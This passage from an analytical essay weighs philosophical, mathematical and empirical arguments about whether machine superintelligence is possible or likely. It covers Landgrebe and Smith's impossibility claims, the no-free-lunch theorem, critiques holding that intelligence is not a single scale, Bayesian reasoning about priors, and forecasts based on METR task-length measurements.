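Landgrebe and Smith also answer three arguments for machine intelligence in their 2026 paper. The first relies on the universal approximation theorem, which shows that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy within a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network can reproduce it.

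They reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will find it. It also assumes a fixed function and a fixed range of inputs, whereas the right response to a situation may change as the world changes. These are fair points. The theorem removes only one possible objection, that networks cannot represent intelligent behaviour at all, and it is not evidence that anyone can train a network to behave intelligently.

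In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch, building on work by Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. According to the argument from physical simulation, the brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the exact equations and starting state for roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. This is a good reason not to expect anyone to build a mind by simulating every particle in a brain. But they explicitly do not claim that a complex system would be impossible to compute if people knew its equations and starting state. Their objection therefore shows that people lack the knowledge to run the simulation, which is weaker than the impossibility they set out to prove.

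They also object that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and could not predict an open world. This objection is less persuasive, because a living person also follows only one course of events and cannot predict the world. If the simulation responded to new situations as that person would, it would be just as intelligent.

The last argument they answer is that AI systems score well on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. They reply that many of the scores are unreliable, partly because of contamination, in which test questions or answers get into the training data and a model can score well by remembering them. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems from public software projects. The solutions were public too. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset,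 after finding that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected solutions that worked. Landgrebe and Smith reasonably count this against the benchmark, but a test that rejects correct answers makes a model look worse than it is. Because the sample consisted of problems the model had trouble with, the share of flawed problems in the whole benchmark could be much lower.

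SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, includes private code that models should not have seen. When it appeared, the leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with over 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that part of the gap is due to longer and harder tasks, so the gap does not measure contamination alone.

Scores can mislead in other ways. When researchers hid the wrong options of multiple-choice questions, some commercial models could still guess them, which suggests that the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. AI models that grade other models tend to give longer answers higher grades. Goodhart's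 law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target, explains much of this.

This is a good reason to distrust small differences between benchmark scores and to prefer new or private tests. As Landgrebe and Smith admit, it is not evidence that machine intelligence is impossible. Contamination also cannot explain results such as the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, because there was no solution for the model to memorize.

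### Practical and logical impossibility

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, argues in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that the first edition of the book shows at most that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematics. To show that it is logically impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to prove that no future mathematics could make it possible.

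They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. That proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Rapaport finds nothing like this in the book, which often refers to "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model. The book does argue that the necessary revolution in mathematics will never come, but relies on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. People could have raised the same doubt about calculus before it was invented.

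Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport thinks this is a poor comparison because a perpetual motion machine would break well-established laws of physics, while AGI would break no known laws.

He questions whether a machine would need a perfect model in any case. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. People drive without it, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. All models leave things out, including the ones in people's heads, and a creature that tried to take in everything could not act. Weather forecasters have no complete model of the atmosphere, but their forecasts for the next few days are good enough to plan by.

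One could answer that a practical impossibility would be enough to prevent superintelligence, because if people never found the necessary mathematics, it wouldn't matter that they could have. But that they never will is a prediction about future research, and the book's record on predictions is mixed. Rapaport quotes its claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network that responds appropriately to any conversation as a whole. ChatGPT appeared within weeks of the book. Rapaport thought in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, though without understanding what it wrote. Smith maintained in 2024 that nothing in the book's arguments had changed.

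### Whether people escape the problem

People, too, can learn only from the past. A doctor facing a new disease or an investor in a financial crisis has no examples from the future. If a changing world made learning from the past useless, it would make human learning useless too.

Landgrebe and Smith respond that the human brain can react suitably to new situations without preparation, which is what they mean by intelligence. But they also think the brain is purely physical, so a finite physical object can deal with a complex, non-ergodic world. They therefore need a further reason why no machine could do the same. They argue that machines depend on mathematical models, and that people cannot construct such models for these abilities, even with the help of learning algorithms. But evolution produced the brain without constructing a model of anything, and engineers do not have to understand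 what a trained network has learned.

People's advantage is also easy to overstate. They cope well with an unexpected question at dinner, but they are poor at predicting the stock market, which is one of Smith's examples of a complex system. A machine could predict the market better than people do and still be wrong most of the time.

A machine also does not need to model a brain to outperform one. Rapaport recalls the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly although they still do not understand feathers. Chess programs beat every human player without a model of how people think about chess. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that chess is a logic system, while managing a company or settling a dispute means dealing with complex systems. This is a better argument than the one about modelling the brain, and current systems may well be worse at such tasks than at mathematics.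 But Smith also said that AI would never have any success at any task that involves creativity, and that is hard to reconcile with the original proofs of 2026.

### From an idealised task to a real machine

The theorems behind these arguments are sound, but each is about an idealised task, and applying it to real machines takes a further assumption. Gödel's theorem limits consistent formal systems, so Lucas and Penrose must assume that people know their own reasoning is consistent. Van Rooij and colleagues have a theorem about learning every distribution that a computer can sample, and they must assume that human behaviour is one of those that are hard to learn. Landgrebe and Smith can show that learning from the past comes without a guarantee, but they must also assume that intelligence requires one. None of these assumptions has been proved, and the last is false of people, who are intelligent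 without such a guarantee.

A limit that applies equally to people and machines cannot prevent superintelligence, because Bostrom defines it only by comparison with people. A successful proof would have to identify something that people can do and no machine could, then show that a machine without that ability would fall behind people in many fields. That would require a precise description of human ability, which nobody has yet produced.

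## Whether general superiority to humans is a coherent idea

If nobody can describe human ability precisely, it may also be unclear what exceeding it would mean. Some critics argue that intelligence is not a single quantity, so no mind can be more intelligent than another in general. In their view, the prediction that machines will become "smarter than humans" is too confused to be true or false.

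### Many kinds of intelligence

Kevin Kelly, who coined "thinkism", argued in a 2017 essay on The Technium that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale. He complains that people imagine it as something like loudness, with small animals at the quiet end, geniuses at the loud end, and superintelligence louder still. He points out that no measurement puts animals as different as a gorilla, an octopus, a parrot and a squirrel in order. Squirrels, he says, can remember where they left thousands of acorns, which is far beyond any person, but they are dim in other ways.

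Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but his examples support only the claim that some minds cannot be ranked, because each is better than the other at something. Other pairs are easy to rank. Most people would call a gorilla more intelligent than an earthworm, since it is hard to name any kind of thinking that the worm does better.

Kelly also predicts that machines will exceed people in many respects, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". A machine that did everything better than people would prove him wrong, so the idea of general superiority must be meaningful. He supports his prediction with the history of physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. However, people have had little reason to combine unrelated physical abilities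 in one machine, such as a crane that can also thread a needle. Abilities are easier to combine in software, and one language model can already translate, write programs and answer medical questions.

He also argues from engineering that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist. This is often true, but a superintelligence only has to beat people, who are not the best possible specialists. A chip made only for chess could be faster than a general-purpose laptop, but a chess program on a laptop still beats every grandmaster.

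### Minds made for an environment

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, also denied that general intelligence exists, in a 2017 essay mainly about self-improvement. Mind Matters' *Software pioneer says general superhuman artificial intelligence is very unlikely* (2018) quotes his view that an octopus's intelligence is "specialized in the problem of being an octopus", and that a person's intelligence is specialized in the problem of being human. Chollet imagined putting a newly created human brain into an octopus at the bottom of the sea. He doubted that the brain would learn to use the body or survive for more than a few days, because human brains come prepared for hands and a head that turns.

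In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky agrees that no mind would work in every environment, since human intelligence would be useless if the past were no guide to the future. But people can solve a far wider range of problems than octopuses can, which is why people have been able to walk on the Moon. A person could never control eight arms by instinct, but could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console, much as people learn to fly aeroplanes.

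Chollet also thinks that surroundings limit what a clever individual can achieve. He sees no evidence that people with an IQ of 170 have more impact in their fields than people with an IQ of 130. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so we can learn little from comparing them about what a very different mind could do. Similarly, someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would not have predicted that humans could build a rocket.

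In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a chosen range of tasks. The result depends on the choice of tasks, but a machine could score higher than people. So even if intelligence always depends on an environment, people can still compare two minds in the same one.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet's most technical evidence is the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Roughly, the theorem is that every learning method does equally well on average across all possible problems. If so, no mind could be better than another at learning in general.

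Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain it with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose that somebody has tried six kinds and disliked them all. There are four possibilities for the other two. One learner expects more of the same and predicts that both will be nasty. A contrarian predicts that both will be tasty. The table shows how many of the two predictions each learner gets right:

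| The two untried kinds | "More of the same" | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| Both nasty | 2 | 0 |
| First nasty, second tasty | 1 | 1 |
| First tasty, second nasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both tasty | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

A learner that predicted one of each would also average 1. The same thing happens with any number of untried cases, because each case is tasty in exactly half of the possible labellings, so any prediction about it is right half the time. If f is a labelling and every labelling is equally likely, then

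E_f[share of unseen cases that the learner gets wrong] = 1/2

for every learner, whatever it has seen.

The proof is correct, but it depends on treating the four rows as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that six bad bowls tell you nothing about the seventh. On the same assumption, a coin that has landed heads a thousand times in a row is no more likely to land heads than tails next time. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier researchers who described this as a universe in which learning is impossible. No learner does better than another there because none can learn anything.

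Now suppose that kinds of oatmeal usually resemble each other, so that the first row has a probability of 70% and the others have 10% each. The first learner gets 1.6 predictions right on average (0.7 × 2 + 0.1 + 0.1), while the contrarian gets 0.4. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert explains that a method's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the real world.

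The real world seems to favour some learners over others. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure how simple a piece of data is by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. A short program can produce a million heads in a row, but most sequences of heads and tails cannot be produced by a program much shorter than the sequence itself. Fewer than one sequence in 500,000 can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real data, by contrast, contain many patterns and can usually be compressed.

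Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple patterns, even outside the fields they were designed for. They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still fitted the correct labels better than random labels. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, argue on theoretical grounds that a single preference for simplicity is enough to succeed in every domain that has some structure.

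Yudkowsky gives a good example of what "more general" can mean here. One rule always predicts heads with a probability of 73%, which is ideal for one particular bent coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead learns from the tosses. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next head a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 151/227, or about 67%. It soon does almost as well as the fixed rule on that bent coin, and much better on most others. It cannot detect that heads and tails are alternating, but a person can. Laplace's rule therefore handles a wider range of likely worlds than the fixed rule, and a person handles a wider range than Laplace's rule. The theorem does not rule out a machine that handles a wider range than a person.

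A weaker version of the theorem holds without the assumption about probabilities. For any fixed method of learning from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. So no such method is best at everything, but a superintelligence only has to outperform people on problems from the world people live in.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument resurfaced in December 2025, when Yann LeCun dismissed the idea of general intelligence on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports him saying that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. He gave the example of chess, which he said people play badly because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

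Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thought it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

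According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, LeCun agreed with Hassabis about what brains can do in theory, but answered that they are very inefficient at most problems. Both men have a point. A person with a pencil can multiply two 1,000-digit numbers by the usual school method, but this takes about a million single-digit multiplications, or eleven and a half days without sleep at one a second.

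LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. They also use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as the number of tasks grows, so one that tried to learn everything would learn nothing well. They favor specialized systems, with one AI to predict how proteins fold and another to fold laundry.

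This may be partly right, since training on one task can make a network worse at another, and many large models send each input to a specialised part of the network. But training on one task can also improve performance on another when the two have something in common, as the paper acknowledges. If specialised networks work best, developers can connect several of them. Bostrom's definition allows for a network of computers, so the protein expert and the laundry expert could belong to the same superintelligence.

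The goal that the paper proposes for the field also undermines any use of the paper as an argument against superintelligence. That goal is "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do and to perform useful tasks they cannot. The system does not have to master every task at once, but developers could have a thousand copies each learn a different profession, and together the copies would come close to what Bostrom described.

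LeCun's dispute with Hassabis is therefore mostly about what to call the goal and how to reach it. According to Columbia Engineering's account of one of his talks, he hates the term "artificial general intelligence" but considers human-level machine intelligence achievable. His remarks about chess even make superintelligence sound easier, because if people are narrow specialists who do many things badly, machines could surpass them in many ways.

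### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are an enormous number of possible goals and environments, and no natural way to list or weight them, so any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary.

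Suppose a person scores 70 for reasoning and 80 for vision, while a machine scores 95 and 50. If both abilities count equally, the person is ahead, 75 to 72.5. If reasoning counts twice as much as vision, the machine is ahead, 80 to about 73. Which one ranks higher depends on the weighting, and neither weighting is obviously right.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities, sometimes within a single field, in patterns nobody would expect from a person. GPT-5.3 fits this description because it scored perfectly on children's mathematics but guessed almost at random about rotated shapes. OpenAI's agents also fit, since they are far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the software that serves models. Another example is the Go program KataGo, which lost repeatedly to an amateur's trick.

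People who know only human minds can easily misread such results. Some image classifiers make odd mistakes, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, and critics have taken this as proof that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare these mistakes to optical illusions, which fool people but don't show that they lack intelligence. They are equally critical of enthusiasts who cite a machine's high IQ score, because IQ tests predict other abilities in people but may not do so in machines.

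This is a sensible rule about evidence, but odd errors can still matter. A diagnostic system that outperformed doctors on 99 patients and then prescribed poison to the hundredth would not be a better doctor. Such errors count against the machine's ability in medicine, whatever we can infer from them about its intelligence in other fields.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will probably remain better than machines at some things as long as their architectures differ. They therefore think a mixture of extraordinary abilities and real deficits is much more likely than superintelligence. A difference in architecture explains why machines and people fail at different things, but it does not show that machines will always be worse than people at some of them. Chess programs work very differently from human brains, and people no longer beat the best of them. Developers can also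 look for a machine's weak points and train it on them. The prediction might still hold for a long time, especially where nobody can check the results.

### Better without a single scale

A machine can be better than people overall even if intelligence has no single scale. Imagine that the machine in the earlier example improves until it scores 95 for reasoning and 85 for vision. The person still has 70 and 80, so the machine is ahead at both, and it no longer matters how anyone weights them. In general, let mᵢ be the machine's score at task i, pᵢ the best person's score, and wᵢ the positive weight that someone gives the task. The machine's overall lead is

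Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − pᵢ),

which is positive for every choice of weights if the machine is ahead at every task. Economists call this kind of superiority Pareto dominance. One doesn't even need the weights to establish it, because it is enough to know which of the two is better at each task.

Bostrom's definition compares the machine with the best people in each field, without combining the results into an overall score. Kelly's animals cannot be ranked because each is better than the others at something, but that problem would not arise for a machine that was better than people at everything.

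The word "nearly" in the definition complicates matters slightly, because it allows a machine to trail humans in some fields. Suppose a machine leads by 20 points in nine fields and trails by 30 in a tenth. It is ahead overall as long as the tenth field carries less than 40% of the total weight. Someone who gave that field more weight could reasonably deny that the machine was superior, but most disagreements about weights would not change which side was ahead.

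A critic can also divide fields into tasks so narrow that nobody is superior to anybody else at all of them. The world's best physicist may know less about a particular magnet than the technician who looks after it, and parents are better than any stranger at guessing why their own child is crying. But people still judge one physicist to be better than another by comparing their performance across the field, and the same standard can apply to machines.

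### One person or a whole society

Another objection is that comparing a machine with a person ignores where human intelligence comes from. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human achievements, including scientific ones, depend on shared language, cooperation and learning accumulated over generations. They call the usual comparison a category error, and add that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate.

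They are right about people, but a language model draws on the same inherited knowledge. A mathematician learns calculus from books that other people wrote, and so does the model. We can therefore fairly compare what each can do with that education, just as we can compare two mathematicians.

Some comparisons between machines and humans already involve more than one person. Erdős's unit distance conjecture stood for 80 years, and any mathematician was free to try to disprove it, alone or with others. OpenAI's model disproved it, which the whole profession had not managed to do, though the model used the profession's ideas. Outperforming all of humanity at everything would be a far higher standard. In his 2014 book, Bostrom treats matching humanity's combined abilities as a separate, later stage, so a machine could be superintelligent without reaching it.

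The claim that AI systems do not cooperate was out of date when it appeared. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research system in which a lead agent divides a question among several helpers. On the company's own test, it did 90% better than a single agent, although it used far more computation. Large groups of OpenAI's agents later settled the Navier–Stokes problem, with some help from staff in passing ideas between them. Agents can divide up work and build on each other's results, though they do not form friendships or share moral commitments as colleagues do.

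More agents do not always help. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a sceptical blog post from March 2026, points out that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent.

Its author cites the diminishing returns to academic research as one sign that collective intelligence does not keep growing with group size, and asks whether the two effects might roughly cancel out. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against thousands of people who discussed their moves online with help from four strong young players.

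In a December 2025 study, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with several kinds of team. On financial analysis, where agents could work on separate parts of a problem, the best kind of team did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. The agents used much of their limited computation to coordinate with each other. Newer models may well coordinate better, but the study gives little support to the idea that many mediocre agents will automatically add up to a superintelligence.

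Human groups have the same difficulty, and a developer who finds that a team of agents does worse than a single agent can use just one. The collective objection is therefore a reason not to assume that agents' abilities add up, but it does not show that machines cannot surpass people, either singly or in groups.

### A threshold without a sharp edge

The critics are right that nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins. Bostrom's definition does not specify how many fields count as "nearly every" field, or how large a lead the machine needs. People also tend to move the threshold as machines approach it. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's work on Gemini, told an interviewer he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago. But he thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

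A vague threshold can still have clear cases on either side. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but someone who is seven feet tall certainly qualifies. Similarly, a pocket calculator is not a superintelligence, but a machine that did better science than any scientist, gave better legal advice than any lawyer and negotiated better than any diplomat would be one under any reasonable reading of the definition.

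The vagueness matters most while machines surpass people in some fields but not others. If progress stays uneven, machines may be far better than people at mathematics and programming for years while remaining worse at choosing research questions or running a school. Informed people could then agree about everything the machines can do and still disagree about whether superintelligence has arrived. A useful forecast therefore has to specify the fields and the size of the lead, as well as the date.

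## Whether superintelligence should be judged very unlikely before it appears

A critic who cannot show that superintelligence is impossible may still think it very unlikely, but needs a reason for giving it a low probability. One common reason is that nobody understands intelligence well enough to build it. Others are that extraordinary predictions rarely come true, and that this one depends on too many separate assumptions all being correct.

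### Not knowing how

Benzon relied on this reason when he compared AI with a flight to Mars. He wrote on New Savanna that no AI technology of 2014 was as close to intelligence as the Moon flights were to a Mars flight.

But neither evolution nor the builders of language models needed a theory of intelligence, and other inventions also came before the theory that explains them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a mine by 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot founded the theory of heat engines. Not knowing how intelligence works makes it hard to plan or to predict a date, but it isn't a reason to think success is unlikely or far off.

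Some feared events deserve a very low probability. Maciej Ceglowski, a web developer, opened his 2016 talk, published on Idle Words, with an example. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, because there is no comparable theory of intelligence. Without one, it is as hard to justify saying that superintelligence will almost certainly not appear as saying that it will appear soon. Ceglowski thinks intelligence probably has some natural limit, but he also thinks nobody knows whether that limit is twice the human level or sixty thousand times it.

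### Extraordinary claims

Williams gives a more general reason for caution, which is that crazy things rarely happen and extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Bayes' rule shows how much evidence is enough:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If someone gives superintelligence within ten years a 1% chance, the odds are 1 to 99. An event with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 99, or 2.9%. Five such events raise them to 243 to 99, or 71%. Several pieces of fairly ordinary evidence can therefore add up to extraordinary evidence.

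This works only if each event adds something new. The AI proofs about fluid flow, 3-SAT and the Riemann hypothesis are all evidence that machines have become very good at problems where a proof checker can verify the answer, so the third should change anyone's mind less than the first. A sceptic who always expected machines to master mathematics but not diplomacy has little reason to change their view.

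The starting probability depends on the reference class, the group of past cases with which someone compares the new one. Laplace's rule of succession can illustrate this. After n years without success, it gives a chance of 10/(n + 11) that success will come within the next ten. AI research got its name in 1956, so there have been 70 years without a superintelligence, and the rule gives 12%. Someone who counts from the beginnings of farming, roughly 10,000 years ago, gets 0.1%. A third person might look at past prophecies that the world was about to change beyond recognition, and start at one in a million. The same evidence, with a likelihood ratio of three each time, then leads to very different conclusions:

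| Starting probability | After one event | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 29% | 79% | 97% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 21% | 71% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 20% |
| One in a million | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.02% |

None of these classes is obviously the right one. Laplace's rule would have given the first year of AI research a 50% chance of success, which is absurd. Counting from the start of farming ignores that hardly anyone tried to build a thinking machine before the twentieth century. The class of failed prophecies includes predictions based on scripture as well as predictions based on measured trends.

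Fisher and Severini find a similar problem in the wider debate, which they think is mostly about the history of technology rather than AI itself. Kurzweil accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off, but argues that each one builds on the last, so growth as a whole stays exponential. Whether someone expects AI to plateau therefore depends on whether they see it as one technology or as a series in which new methods take over from old ones. A low starting probability for superintelligence is reasonable if the choice of reference class is defended, but the phrase "extraordinary claims" is not a defence of that choice.

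### Multiplying the premises

Ceglowski listed six premises that he thought Bostrom's argument for a runaway intelligence explosion needed. He did not put numbers on them, but a critic could do so like this:

| Premise | Sample probability |
|---|---|
| Thinking minds exist | 100% |
| The brain is ordinary matter, which people could in principle copy | 95% |
| Minds far more intelligent than ours are possible | 90% |
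| Computers can still become much smaller and faster | 90% |
| An artificial mind would work at electronic speed and could redesign itself without relearning everything | 70% |
| It would want to improve itself, and would keep doing so | 50% |

The product is about 27%, even though each premise is at least 50% likely. If the last five premises were each 60% likely, the product would be under 8%.

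When a critic multiplies the probabilities of an argument's premises, the result depends a lot on how many premises the critic splits it into. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while twelve give 7%. Almost any prediction looks unlikely if it is split into enough steps, unless the later probabilities are raised to reflect the assumption that the earlier steps are true.

Multiplying the probabilities of an argument's premises is correct only if each number is the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones are true. Suppose three premises all depend on whether minds are easy to engineer, which has a 50% chance. If they are easy, each premise is 90% likely, and if they are not, each is 30% likely. Each premise is then 60% likely overall, and treating them as independent gives 0.6³, or about 22%. The right answer is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.3³, or about 38%, because the premises tend to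 be true together.

The list also covers only one route to superintelligence, an intelligence explosion. Superintelligence could arrive without one, and an AI doesn't have to want to improve itself if its developers put it to work on its successor. Suppose the explosion has a 27% chance of happening, and that if it doesn't, there is still a 20% chance of reaching superintelligence gradually. The total chance is then 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.20, or about 42%.

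Multiplying the probabilities of the premises is still a good check on detailed scenarios. A story that specifies which company builds a superintelligence, in which month, and with what political results is much less likely to be true than the claim that somebody builds one.

### The forecasting record

In 2022, 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of successful prediction, took part in a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. For one of them, participants predicted when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This happened in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Participants also predicted language models' scores on three tests, and most guessed too low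 on all three. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

A single surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, even though they all reflect progress in the same kind of system. The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 600,000, but the real figure was 10,000.

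The same superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 1%, and the experts put it at 9%. Their mistakes about AI are a reason to doubt those estimates, but not to accept the opposite view. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views of long-term risks. It also found that individual forecasters did no better than simply extending the current trend would have.

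Extending trends has also failed badly. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists in which 17% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence in 20 years. It also notes that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when people are asked.

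Experts have made equally bold negative forecasts. At a 2006 conference, 41% of the 123 people who answered said machines would *never* simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave an even chance that machines would be able to do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2040. Only 4% said the chance would never reach 50%. The difference may come from who answered and how the question was worded. In the later survey, only 31% of those invited replied, and many had attended conferences on AGI.

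A few early forecasts did well. Williams points to a 2021 scenario for the years up to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project. But one forecaster's success, picked out after the event, is weak evidence that the same person's next predictions will be right.

### The length of tasks that AI can finish

Many current forecasts extend METR's measurements of task length. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to AI models, and fits a curve to the results. A simple version is

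p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where p is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time t, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. If k is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT, four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models had reached about a working week and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours by the summer of 2028. At seven months per doubling, the average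 pace since 2019, it would take until early 2030.

Even people close to the measurements have underestimated progress. In January, Cotra predicted that the horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours. Within two months, Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the prediction looked too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

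However, the measurements are very imprecise for the longest time horizons. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks that long. That range equals about 13 months of progress at the recent rate. The broad trend seems more reliable. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with a larger set of tasks, the new horizons mostly fell within the old margins of error.

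The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that software scores the original tasks automatically, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. The human completion times also come from a small and unrepresentative group. Success at tidy tasks is some evidence about messy ones, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. But performance on the two kinds of task could improve at very different speeds.

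Naam offers evidence that they do. At an 80% success rate, AI handles tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay the forecasts by only about five doublings, or a year and a half. But Naam finds that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

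OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, which is fast progress. But an agent that succeeds about a third of the time is useful only if someone can easily tell which attempts succeeded.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The boldest prominent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that 2027 will probably see the arrival of an AI researcher so good that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. That level of ability is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

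Their main reason is METR's report on Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now use several methods, most of which give dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

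The group has also changed its mind repeatedly. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2027, though Kokotajlo says the group's own estimates were already later than that. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that by January 2026 the group's new model put superintelligence in 2034. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February the group judged progress to be about two-thirds as fast as in the scenario. An estimate that moves by several years and back again within months is not very reliable, even though it is right to change a forecast when the evidence changes.

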